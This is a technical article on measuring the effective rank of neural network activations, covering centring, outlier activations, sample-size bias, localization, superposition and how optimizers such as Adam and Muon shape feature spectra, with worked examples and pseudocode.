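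A few very common tokens make up much of the data in text. In a corpus of 10.26 billion tokens, Jha and Reagen found that 30 token types (0.06% of the vocabulary) made up a third of all occurrences, the next 1,215 types made up another third, and the remaining 49,059 made up the last third. A covariance over all tokens therefore gives rare tokens, which are 98% of the vocabulary, only a third of the weight. Jha and Reagen computed a separate covariance for each group and found that the gap between AdamW and Muon differed from one group to another.

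### Centring

Skipping the subtraction of the mean adds one extra term to the covariance:

$$\frac1N\sum_i z_i z_i^\top = C + \bar z\,\bar z^\top .$$

The extra term has rank one and size $\|\bar z\|^2$, the squared length of the mean vector. If the mean is large, this single direction can dominate the spectrum. Suppose the features have a total variance of 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and a mean with squared length 9 that is perpendicular to all of them. After centring, every formula gives 100. Without centring, the mean accounts for 90% of the total and each other direction for 0.1%, so the entropy rank is about 2.2 and the participation ratio about 1.2.

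Centring usually raises the rank but can lower it. If half of the inputs lie at $(1,1)$ and half at $(-1,1)$, the rank is 2 before centring and 1 after. *Centering before Pruning* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, reports an uncentred entropy rank and explicitly does not assume that centring would increase it.

To count the directions along which inputs differ, one should subtract the mean, because it is the same for every input.

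The lowest ranks in the optimizer literature may be low largely because the features were not mean-centred. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a set of images in 1,000 classes, Ruan and colleagues report entropy ranks that average 1.86 across layers for Adam, 3.39 for SGD and 6.88 for Muon. Taken literally, the Adam figure means that features for 1,000 classes vary along about two directions. The paper's appendix mentions mean-centring only in the method for a separate plot of similarities between input embeddings, not in its description of how to build the feature matrix. The ranks, as described, are therefore uncentred.

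Class averaging makes the mean more prominent because it shrinks the variation around the mean without changing the mean. The average entropy rank of 1.86 also implies one dominant direction. Entropy rank is never below stable rank, so the top direction must hold at least 54% of the energy on average. That direction is most likely the mean, but the published values aren't enough to confirm it.

Even the gap between Adam and Muon could come from the mean. Two networks could have the same centred features, spread evenly over 100 directions, but different means. If the squared length of the mean were 12 times the total variance in one network and 2.5 times in the other, their uncentred entropy ranks would be 1.9 and 6.8, close to the averages for Adam and Muon. Real spectra aren't this simple. The second network would have 74% of its energy in the top ten directions, whereas Ruan and colleagues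 found 89% for Muon. But the example shows that the published ranks alone don't establish that Muon's features vary along more directions. Ruan and colleagues' theorem about Muon doesn't establish this either, since the features in its simplified model have a mean of zero. Repeating the measurement on centred features would settle the question.

### Very large activations

Centring doesn't remove a huge value that occurs in only a few tokens. In trained transformers, a few units reach values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that these values occur at a single token position and change little between inputs. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found that in GPT-2 Medium the same units are outliers at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token.

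One unit with such extreme values can bring the measured effective rank close to 1. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Suppose a layer has 1,536 independent units of variance 1, and one token in every 512 has a value of 8,000 in one particular unit. That unit's variance is about 125,000, against 1,535 for all the others together. It accounts for 98.8% of the total variance, and the entropy rank is about 1.2.

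Real models come close to this. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) examined a 1,024-unit intermediate layer in which one direction held 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank of the covariance was 1.06, which fits the entropy formula. The model was healthy, but its effective rank was already so close to the minimum of 1 that a drop could not have revealed damage.

Dividing each token's vector by its own root-mean-square value raised the rank of that layer to 309. Every token then has the same energy, so a single token among 512 contributes only 1/512 of the total. Many transformers apply a similar normalisation to each layer's input, so the normalised vectors are closer to what the network uses. But normalising discards any real differences in vector length between tokens, and it doesn't replace centring.

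A milder remedy is to clip the outliers. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five highest-variance units to within three standard deviations of their means and recomputes the ranks. In the models it covers, the largest unit held only about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five about 19%. Clipping is less effective against a rare, huge value, because that value inflates the standard deviation used to set the limit. In the example with 8,000, the standard deviation is about 353, so clipping reduces the value only to about 1,075, and the unit still holds about 60% of the variance. Dropping the first token of each sequence is a better check when the outliers occur there.

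These outliers are a particular problem when comparing optimizers. If one optimizer produces them and another doesn't, the raw ranks of the two networks can differ enormously even if the rest of their spectra is the same. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work by Park and colleagues, who trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with an optimizer chosen in place of Adam to avoid favouring individual units. The usual outliers did not appear in that model.

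### Computing the spectrum

The covariance can be computed from running sums, without storing the activations. The pseudocode below processes two halves of the data separately so that the participation ratio can be corrected for sample size.

```
split the documents at random into halves A and B
for each half h:
    n = 0;  m = zeros(d);  S = zeros(d, d)      # double precision
    for each batch in h:
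        Z = activations(batch)                  # one row per token
        drop the rows for padding tokens
        optionally divide each row by its root-mean-square
        n += number of rows in Z
        m += sum of the rows of Z
        S += transpose(Z) @ Z
    mu = m / n
    C[h] = (S - n * outer(mu, mu)) / (n - 1)

C   = (C[A] + C[B]) / 2
lam = eigenvalues(C), with tiny negative values set to 0
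p   = lam / sum(lam)

entropy_rank        = exp(-sum(p * log(p)))     # skip p = 0
participation_ratio = 1 / sum(p^2)
corrected_ratio     = trace(C[A]) * trace(C[B]) / trace(C[A] @ C[B])
largest_unit_share  = max(diagonal(C)) / trace(C)
mean_share          = |mu|^2 / (|mu|^2 + trace(C))
```

Double precision matters when outliers are present. An outlier of 8,000 has a square of 64 million, and single precision keeps only about seven digits, so rounding can erase the small variances of other directions.

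### Enough independent samples

A feature matrix with $N$ rows has rank at most $N$, or $N-1$ after centring. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu et al., 2025) tracked the entropy rank of a game-playing model's features on minibatches of 256 sequence samples. The model's embeddings had 768 dimensions. If each sequence supplies one row, the measured rank can't exceed 256, even if the features use every dimension.

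Well below that ceiling, a small sample still lowers the result. For the participation ratio the reason is easy to see, because one can write it in terms of pairs of inputs. If $z$ and $z'$ are the centred features of two independent inputs,

$$\frac{1}{R_2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z\cdot z')^2\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|^2\big)^2}.$$

The fewer directions the features use, the more two random inputs overlap. Computing $R_2$ from a sample covariance averages over all $N^2$ pairs, including the $N$ pairs that match an input with itself. An input overlaps with itself completely, so these pairs add about $1/N$:

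$$\frac{1}{\hat R_2}\approx\frac1{R_2}+\frac1N, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \hat R_2\approx\frac{N R_2}{N+R_2}.$$

For a flat spectrum the true value is $d$, so the estimate is about $Nd/(N+d)$. The table gives approximate values for 768 equal directions and normally distributed features:

| Samples | Highest possible rank | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 255 | 192 | 217 |
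| 768 | 767 | 384 | 466 |
| 7,680 | 768 | 698 | 731 |
| 76,800 | 768 | 760 | 764 |

Using ten times as many independent samples as units keeps the error in the participation ratio below about 10%, even in this worst case. Low-rank features need far fewer samples. With 256 samples, a true participation ratio of 10 is estimated as 9.6.

The bias also compresses differences. With 256 samples, a true fall from 768 to 192 would be measured as a fall from 192 to 110. Some papers divide by the maximum, $\min(N,d)$, to compare layers of different widths, but this doesn't remove the bias. With 768 samples, the flat spectrum comes out at 50% of the maximum instead of 100%. Averaging over batches doesn't remove the bias either. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) computes an entropy rank for each batch and reports the mean. For the flat spectrum, the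 average participation ratio of 30 batches of 256 tokens would still be about 192, whereas pooling the same 7,680 tokens gives 698.

**Corrected estimators.** *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar et al., 2025) derives the same law with an added $1/Q$ term for experiments, such as brain recordings, that measure only $Q$ units of a larger population. Its estimator removes the bias from the numerator and denominator by averaging only over sets of different inputs. Centring involves products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four. The ratio of the two unbiased estimates is still slightly biased, but the error is usually negligible.

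On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions, their estimator recovered the right value over a wide range of sample sizes. With 200 inputs and 100 units, the uncorrected estimate would be only about 29. They also tested it on Llama 3, using the last token of each of 483 sentences in nine languages. Because they could record all 4,096 units, correcting for missing inputs was enough, and correcting only for missing units did no better than the naive formula. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate was much too low but still rose toward the middle layers and then fell. They published their code.

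The last estimate in the pseudocode is a simpler correction based on the same principle:

$$\hat R_2 = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_A)\,\operatorname{tr}(C_B)}{\operatorname{tr}(C_AC_B)}.$$

No input appears in both halves, so the formula never pairs an input with itself.

**Correlated tokens.** Many analyses, including *NerVE*, treat every token as an independent sample, but tokens from the same document share a topic and a style. Suppose a layer has 768 directions of equal variance, and half of each token's variance is common to its whole sequence. A batch of 32 sequences of 512 tokens has 16,384 rows. The participation ratio would be about 734 if the rows were independent, but it is about 109 because the batch contains only 32 samples of the shared half. This is why the pseudocode splits the data by document. A split by token would put parts of the same document in both halves, and the correction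 would miss most of the bias.

The problem shrinks as the number of documents grows. Jha and Reagen use about 10.5 million held-out tokens, or roughly 20,000 sequences of 512. Even if each sequence counted as only one sample, the number of samples would be nearly seven times the width of their base layer.

Sampling noise can also raise the estimated rank. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the participation ratio of token vectors, each averaged over several contexts. An average over few contexts retains some noise, roughly equal in every direction, which raises the rank. The variance that causes this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training seeds, so it could distort comparisons between models as well as single values. To correct for this, the paper averages each token over two separate halves of its contexts and uses the covariance between the two averages, in which the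 independent noise cancels in expectation. Class averages, such as those Ruan and colleagues use for images, may need the same correction if each class has few examples.

The entropy rank has no equally simple correction, so the practical test is to recompute it on half of the documents. If the value changes by more than a few percent, the sample is too small.

Measuring effective rank on a large sample of inputs doesn't show how much it varies between training runs. Ruan and colleagues trained their main models with three random seeds. Jha and Reagen trained one model per setting, and their error bars show the spread between layers, not between training runs.

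### Reporting the measurement

Published procedures differ at nearly every step:

| Study | Probe point | Rows | Mean subtracted | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues, GPT-2 | Output of each block | Every validation token | No step given | Entropy rank, squared singular values |
| Ruan and colleagues, vision transformer | Output of each block | One average per class | No step given | Entropy rank, squared singular values |
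| Jha and Reagen | Feed-forward hidden layer, before and after the nonlinearity | About 10.5 million held-out tokens | Yes | Entropy rank and participation ratio |
| Chun and colleagues, Llama 3 | Hidden layers | Last token of each sentence | Yes | Corrected participation ratio |
| *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* | Activations in language models | Tokens of one batch, then a mean over batches | No step given | Entropy rank, unsquared singular values |
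| Pu and colleagues | A hidden layer | 256 sequence samples | No step given | Entropy rank, unsquared singular values |

A reader can interpret a comparison of two optimizers if the paper does the following:

1. Name the layer, its width and the side of the nonlinearity, and give a value for every layer.
2. Use the same inputs for every model, and give the number of documents as well as the number of tokens.
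3. Subtract the mean, and report the share of the total energy that it held.
4. Report the rank with and without per-token normalisation, together with the variance share of the largest unit.
5. For language models, add separate values for common and rare tokens.
6. Give the corrected participation ratio next to the raw one, and the entropy rank on all of the documents and on half of them.
7. Train several seeds per optimizer and show the spread between them.

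## Telling low-dimensional features from localized ones

Effective rank does not measure how individual units, inputs or tasks share the directions that a layer's activity fills. A layer's features can be localized without having low effective rank, or the reverse. For example, the most localized code possible for ten classes also has the highest effective rank that ten classes allow. Papers often conflate the two properties, as Pascanu and colleagues do when they call Shampoo's features "more localized or of lower effective rank".

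### Rotation changes the units but not the spectrum

A rotation replaces every representation $z$ by $Qz$, where $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix. The covariance $C$ becomes $QCQ^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so effective rank stays the same. If the next layer multiplies its weights by $Q^\top$, the network's outputs also stay the same. But each unit's activation is now a mixture of several units' original activations, so a unit that responded only to cats may now respond weakly to many other inputs.

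Take a layer of ten units and ten equally frequent classes. In a one-hot code, class $k$ sets unit $k$ to 1 and leaves the others at 0. The covariance is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{10}I - \tfrac{1}{100}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ten ones. Nine of its eigenvalues equal 0.1 and the last, along $\mathbf 1$, is 0. Every formula therefore gives an effective rank of 9. Nine is also the most that ten centred class means can span.

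If class $k$ instead sets all ten units to the value $k$, every unit responds to every class, but the ten points lie on one line and the effective rank is 1. Randomly rotating the one-hot code spreads each class over all the units and keeps the effective rank at 9. Setting a single unit to $k$ and the rest to zero gives a localized code with effective rank 1.

| Code for ten classes | Effective rank | Silent units per input | Units per feature |
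|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 9 | 90% | 1 |
| One-hot, randomly rotated | 9 | 0% | about 4 |
| Value $k$ on all ten units | 1 | 0% | 10 |
| Value $k$ on one unit | 1 | 90% | 1 |

The last column is the effective number of units that carry a feature, defined below.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, studied networks that compute a vector for each node of a graph and pool these vectors into one for the whole graph. The pooling acts on each unit separately, and they varied it from an average toward a maximum. Sharper pooling moved the pooled features closer to single units, while the number of features per effective direction (the number of learned features divided by the entropy rank of the feature directions) stayed nearly constant.

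Their explanation is that average pooling treats all rotations of the space alike, so training does not favor any one of them. Under sharper pooling, large activations receive disproportionately large gradients, which concentrates features in individual units.

### Three meanings of "localized"

Authors may mean that each input activates few units, that each feature occupies few units, or that each task has its own part of the space. Each meaning needs its own measure:

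| Meaning | Measure | Does rotation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few active units per input | Activation sparsity | Yes |
| Few units per feature | Inverse participation ratio over units | Yes |
| A separate subspace per task | Overlap between task subspaces | No |

Activation sparsity is the share of units that are silent, averaged over inputs. A unit counts as silent if its activation is zero or below a small cutoff. Many language models use smooth nonlinearities that rarely produce exact zeros, so some researchers use Hoyer sparsity instead:

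$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(z) = \frac{\sqrt d - \|z\|_1/\|z\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1}.$$

Here $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations and $\|z\|_2$ is the length of the vector. The result is 0 if all $d$ units are equally active and 1 if only one is active.

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) lists effective rank beside Hoyer sparsity as a sparsity metric. An entropy over the entries of one activation vector does measure sparsity, but it is easy to confuse with an entropy over the eigenvalues of a covariance, which is also called effective rank and does not measure sparsity.

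The inverse participation ratio applies to one feature at a time. Let the vector $w$ be the feature's direction in activation space, for instance the mean activation for a class or the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect a concept. Then

$$\mathrm{IPR}(w) = \frac{\sum_j w_j^4}{\big(\sum_j w_j^2\big)^2}.$$

The inverse participation ratio of a feature's weights is 1 for a feature on a single unit and $1/d$ for one spread evenly over $d$ units. Its reciprocal counts units instead of directions, because it is the participation ratio with squared weights in place of eigenvalues.

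Principal directions are a poor choice for $w$. In the one-hot code, nine eigenvalues are equal, so an eigenvalue routine may return any nine perpendicular vectors in their shared eigenspace, most of them spread over many units. The measure would then indicate a distributed code even though each class has its own unit.

For tasks, let $U_A$ and $U_B$ hold the top $k$ principal directions of the features on tasks A and B, as columns. The overlap is

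$$O = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_A^\top U_B\|_F^2 ,$$

which is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces overlap by $k/d$ on average, or 1.3% for ten directions among 768 units. Researchers who study forgetting care most about this kind of localization.

When tasks use separate subspaces, pooling their features raises the effective rank. Suppose two tasks have features with the same mean and total variance, and each task's features vary equally along ten directions. The pooled features have an effective rank of 10 if the two subspaces coincide and 20 if they are perpendicular. A low rank on each task therefore doesn't show whether the tasks share their directions, but a low rank on the pooled data can mean that they do.

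### Sparsity and rank in the same networks

A layer can have high average sparsity because each input activates a different small set of units, or because most units never fire. In the second case the rank is low, since dead units add no directions to the representation.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) reports both measures for networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Leon switched several mechanisms borrowed from neuroscience on and off and ran each variant 20 times. On a parity task, one variant had 86% of its activations silent, 83% of its units dead, and an entropy rank of about 7 out of a possible 1,000.

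On the other task the inputs fell into four clusters, and the network had to group them in pairs that no straight line separates. None of the three variants below had dead units:

| Variant | Silent activations | Entropy rank, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All connections, no fast threshold adjustment | 84% | 19% |
| 35% of connections, no gain adjustment | 84% | 72% |
| Gain adjustment only | 18% | 45% |

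The first two variants are equally sparse, but their ranks differ by a factor of almost four, so sparsity alone doesn't determine rank. The dense network's rank falls between theirs. These ranks use unsquared singular values, and squaring the values could change the size of the gaps. The variants also differ in more than one mechanism, so the table can't show which one changed the rank.

Sparse features can have full effective rank. If $d$ units are statistically independent and have equal variance, the covariance is a multiple of the identity and the effective rank is $d$, however rarely each unit fires. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) trains image models toward roughly this ideal, with features that are both sparse and high in entropy. About 95% of the entries in its learned representations were zero.

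Sparsity and effective rank are less closely connected in large language models. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports how many activations can be set to zero while the model keeps 99% of its accuracy. In larger models, more activations could be set to zero and effective rank was lower relative to width. Within the feed-forward layers, however, the gate's activations had about the same effective rank as the intermediate activations (the product of the gate and a second projection), but fewer gate activations could be set to zero.

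### Superposition: more features than directions

So far each feature has had its own direction, but many interpretability researchers think that real networks store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Under this idea, called the superposition hypothesis, a layer with a few thousand units could represent millions of concepts. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in small networks.

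*Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in two dimensions, whose directions $f_1,\dots,f_5$ are unit vectors forming a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. A feature's reading is the projection of the activity onto its direction. If $f_1$ alone is active with strength 1, its reading is 1. If its neighbour $f_2$ is also active with strength 1, the reading for $f_1$ rises to $1+\cos 72^\circ = 1.31$. If $f_3$, which is 144° away, is active instead of $f_2$, the reading falls to 0.19, so $f_1$ looks almost inactive.

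Such errors are tolerable only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is active on 1% of inputs, an input that activates $f_1$ also activates at least one of the other four about 4% of the time. That rises to 94% if each is active on half of the inputs.

The effective rank of the pentagon is 2. If the five features vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance is

$$C = \sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{5} f_i f_i^\top = \tfrac52\,\sigma^2 I,$$

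because five evenly spaced unit vectors contribute equally to both axes. Two perpendicular features with variance $\tfrac52\sigma^2$ each produce exactly the same matrix. No function of the covariance can tell five overlapping features from two separate ones, whichever formula one picks and however many inputs one collects.

*Toy Models of Superposition* defines a feature's dimensionality as its share of the available space:

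$$D_i = \frac{\|f_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat f_i\cdot f_j)^2},$$

where $\hat f_i$ is $f_i$ scaled to length 1. Each feature in the pentagon has a dimensionality of $2/5$. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have $1/2$ each, and a network can tell them apart by sign as long as they aren't active together. When features pack efficiently, their dimensionalities add up to the number of dimensions. Effective rank is thus closer to the total space available than to the number of features sharing it.

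If a network has learned more features than the rank of its activity, some of the features must overlap. Pertl and colleagues found runs in which the pooled features spanned fewer directions than the number of classes the network had learned, although accuracy stayed high.

Superposition also differs from a lack of localization. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts may belong to a layer in superposition or to a rotated one-hot code, which has a separate direction for every concept.

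### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

Counting features requires a list of them, which for real networks usually comes from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each entry, which is a direction in activation space, as a candidate feature.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, apply the entropy formula to these entries instead of the eigenvalues. With $z_{i,s}$ as the activation of entry $i$ on sample $s$,

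$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_j\sum_s |z_{j,s}|},\qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The result $F$ is an effective number of features. Dividing it by the number of units gives a measure of superposition, which can exceed 1, unlike effective rank divided by the number of units.

In the first feed-forward layer analysed in Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 dictionary entries were active and $F$ was 5,600. (A figure caption in the same paper gives about 10,000 for that layer.) The layer's output has 512 units, so its effective rank is at most 512.

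These counts depend on how the autoencoder is trained. On a small parity task, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, $F$ kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only under identical settings. In toy networks with known features, their estimate correlated at 0.94 with the reference value.

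They also found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, cut $F$ by up to half. Earlier work had shown that dropout spreads each feature over several units, so the feature survives when some of them are off. If that happened here, the features became less localized while their number fell.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured rank and dictionary features on the same activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy rank was about 60% of the model's 4,096 dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). They subtracted the mean but used unsquared singular values, so noise may account for part of the 90%.

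Wang and colleagues then trained autoencoders with a million entries on the attention outputs of one layer. Standard training left 87% of the entries dead, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens. Initializing the entries within the directions of highest variance and using an optimizer suited to sparse activity left less than 1% dead. The number of live entries rose from about 130,000 to more than 990,000 for the same activations, which had about 2,500 effective directions. However, layers with lower effective rank had more dead entries, and Wang and colleagues leave the cause open.

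Researchers also apply effective rank to the dictionary. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes it from how often entries activate together, so it is high when entries activate in varied combinations rather than a few recurring ones. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) gives each feature a block of several dimensions and measures the rank of the activity inside the block. In the image model DINOv3, features occupied about three dimensions on average, so treating each feature as a single direction is a simplification.

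Researchers have not settled how many features a trained network holds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the features a layer can represent, those that can be read out together, and those the network can compute with. It treats dictionary size as a training choice. According to the survey, one can test whether a layer holds more features than dimensions only after specifying a list of features, an error tolerance and a type of decoder. It found no reports of such a test on a trained network.

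## Why optimizers leave different spectra

Researchers have offered four explanations for why two optimizers leave the same network with different covariance spectra: the order in which the network learns its directions, the noise in small batches, the form of weight decay, and unnecessary movement of the weights during training. One can check the mathematics behind the first three in small models. The fourth is an intuition, which Pascanu and colleagues use to explain Shampoo's lower effective rank.

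### Strong directions first, or all at once

A two-layer linear network outputs $W_2W_1x$. If its inputs are whitened (zero mean, unit variance and uncorrelated), it has to learn the matrix $M=\mathbb{E}[yx^\top]$, whose singular values $\lambda_i$ give the strength of each relationship between inputs and outputs. If the singular vectors of the weights line up with those of $M$, each direction evolves independently of the others. Along one direction, let $\lambda$ be the singular value of $M$, $b$ that of the first layer and $a$ that of the second. The network's strength along that direction is $\theta = ab$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(\lambda-ab)^2$.

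Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, changes $a$ at the rate $b(\lambda-\theta)$ and $b$ at the rate $a(\lambda-\theta)$. If the two layers start out equal, then $a=b=\sqrt\theta$. The product rule gives $2\theta(\lambda-\theta)$, and a change in the unit of time removes the 2:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\theta(\lambda-\theta),\qquad \theta(t)=\frac{\lambda}{1+(\lambda/\theta_0-1)\,e^{-\lambda t}}.$$

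Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this S-shaped curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Growth is proportional to $\theta$, so a direction near zero hardly moves at first, and the time needed to learn it is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$.

Orthogonalized descent, which is Muon without momentum, replaces every nonzero singular value of the gradient with one. Both $a$ and $b$ then move toward the target at a fixed speed, however small the gradient is. In the same unit of time,

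$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\;\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta),$$

so $\sqrt\theta$ rises at the constant speed $1/2$ until it reaches $\sqrt\lambda$. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out these dynamics and found a learning time proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$ for two layers. Weak directions therefore finish first.

These strengths are also the eigenvalues of the hidden layer's covariance. The hidden features are $W_1x$, and their covariance $W_1W_1^\top$ has eigenvalues $b^2=\theta$.

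Now let a network learn two directions, with $\lambda=4$ and $\lambda=1$, both starting from $\theta=0.01$:

| Time | Gradient flow: strong, weak | Entropy rank | Orthogonalized: strong, weak | Entropy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 2.00 | 0.01, 0.01 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.48, 0.03 | 1.23 | 0.36, 0.36 | 2.00 |
| 1.8 | 3.08, 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3.0 | 3.99, 0.17 | 1.18 | 2.56, 1.00 | 1.81 |
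| 4.6 | 4.00, 0.50 | 1.42 | 4.00, 1.00 | 1.65 |
| End | 4.00, 1.00 | 1.65 | 4.00, 1.00 | 1.65 |

Under gradient flow, the strong direction reaches half its final value at about $t=1.5$ and the weak one at about $t=4.6$. Between those times, the hidden layer has an effective rank close to one. Under orthogonalized descent, both directions reach 1 by $t=1.8$, and after that only the strong one keeps growing.

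Because the two learning rates have different units, it makes more sense to compare the columns at equal loss than at equal time. When the loss has fallen from about 8.5 to 4.5, the entropy rank is 1.14 under gradient flow and 2.00 under orthogonalized descent.

In this network, however, the difference between optimizers is temporary. Both end at the same solution, with an entropy rank of 1.65. Gradient flow approaches that value from below and orthogonalized descent from above.

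Learning the weak directions late can matter a great deal during training. Vasudeva and colleagues analysed a classification problem in which each direction belongs to a class, and more common classes have stronger directions. Gradient descent learns the common classes first. The researchers proved that its lag behind orthogonalized descent on the rarest class grows at least linearly with time until orthogonalized descent has fitted that class, although both methods converge to the same weights. In their simulations, full Muon with momentum learned the directions at similar rates, as orthogonalized descent does.

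Depth affects the two optimizers differently. With $L$ layers, orthogonalized descent learns a direction in a time proportional to $\lambda^{1/L}$. The strong direction in the example therefore takes four times as long as the weak one with one layer, twice as long with two layers and 1.4 times as long with four. Under gradient flow, a direction grows at the rate $L\,\theta^{2-2/L}(\lambda-\theta)$. The exponent on $\theta$ increases with depth, so small directions stay small for longer.

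Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found the same contrast in a simplified attention layer without softmax. Gradient flow trained the layer's parallel units, called attention heads, one after another, while orthogonalized flow trained them all together.

The equations hold exactly only when the singular vectors are aligned, but Saxe and colleagues found that the curves also fit linear networks started from small random weights, and even a tanh network trained on the same task. They cautioned that the fit to the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

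### When the difference outlasts training

Stopping training early is the simplest way to make a temporary difference between optimizers permanent. For instance, a language model that sees its data once may never finish learning its weakest directions, so its features would reflect the order in which directions were learned.

The initial weights can also make the spectra differ permanently, because the same end-to-end strength $ab$ can come from different values of $a$ and $b$. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) showed that gradient flow preserves $b^2-a^2$ during training, while orthogonalized flow preserves $b-a$ once the weights are aligned. If the initial weights are very small, both quantities are close to zero and both optimizers reach the same balanced solution. But suppose the first layer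 starts at $b=1$ in both directions and the second near zero. Gradient flow then ends with hidden variances of 4.53 and 1.62, and orthogonalized flow with 6.56 and 2.62. The two networks compute the same function, but their entropy ranks are 1.78 and 1.82.

A larger difference can arise when many functions fit the data. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, compare several optimizers in linear networks. They point out that if the data fix every entry of $M$, spectra measured partway through training cannot show that the optimizers are biased toward different solutions. With fewer observations, the order of learning can determine which solution the network reaches. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on only some of the input–output pairings from a task with shared structure. Orthogonalized descent reached the same training loss as SGD but produced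 a hidden layer of higher effective rank.

### Noise from small batches

The equation for orthogonalized descent assumes that the optimizer uses the exact gradient, but in practice it uses an estimate from a batch of examples. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, argue that the noise in this estimate makes Muon return to learning strong directions first.

Orthogonalizing the gradient reduces each direction to the sign of $\lambda-\theta$. With noise $\xi$, the optimizer uses the sign of $\lambda-\theta+\xi$, which is sometimes wrong. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the average step is

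$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\lambda-\theta+\xi)\big]=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda-\theta}{s\sqrt2}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that is nearly straight around zero. If two directions have gaps of 4 and 1 and the noise has $s=1$, the average steps are 1.00 and 0.68. With $s=10$, they are 0.31 and 0.08, close to the 4-to-1 ratio of the gaps. Averaging over noisy signs therefore recovers the size of the gradient that orthogonalization had removed. SGD has no such effect, because its step is linear in the gradient and the noise averages out.

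Jacobs and Burkholz assume that the noise variance is proportional to the loss. If the constant of proportionality is large, the error function stays in its straight part throughout training, and after a change of time the equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sqrt\theta\,(\lambda-\theta).$$

In the two-direction example, the strong direction now reaches half height at $t=0.83$ and the weak one at $t=1.56$. The entropy rank dips to about 1.4 before rising to 1.65, whereas it fell to 1.1 under gradient flow and never went below 1.65 under orthogonalized descent without noise.

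The noise thus restores only part of the ordering. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that their two-layer equation lacks the long delays they saw in experiments with single-example batches. They suggest this may be because they assumed equal noise in every direction, whereas real batch noise has low rank. Depth strengthens the ordering, because with $L$ layers the factor $\sqrt\theta$ becomes $\theta^{1-1/L}$, which approaches the $\theta$ of two-layer gradient flow as $L$ grows. The noise need not be Gaussian. Any symmetric distribution with a smooth, positive density around zero, even one with infinite variance, gives an average step proportional to the gap when the gap is small.

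When many solutions fit, the noise also changes which one training reaches. Jacobs and Burkholz study diagonal networks, in which each weight vector multiplies the previous one entry by entry. From small initial weights, two-layer gradient flow converges to the solution with the smallest sum of $|\theta_i|$, while noisy sign descent with $L$ layers converges to the one with the smallest sum of $|\theta_i|^{1+1/L}$. If the only constraint is $2\theta_1+\theta_2=2$, gradient flow reaches $(1,0)$ and noisy sign descent with two layers reaches about $(0.89, 0.22)$, a ratio of 4 to 1. With 20 layers, the ratio would be about a million to one.

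In one experiment, a 20-layer network of this kind had to recover 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 40 examples. Full-batch sign descent reached a low loss, but its coefficients were dense and wrong. Sign descent recovered the five nonzero coefficients when it used batches of one example or full batches with added noise.

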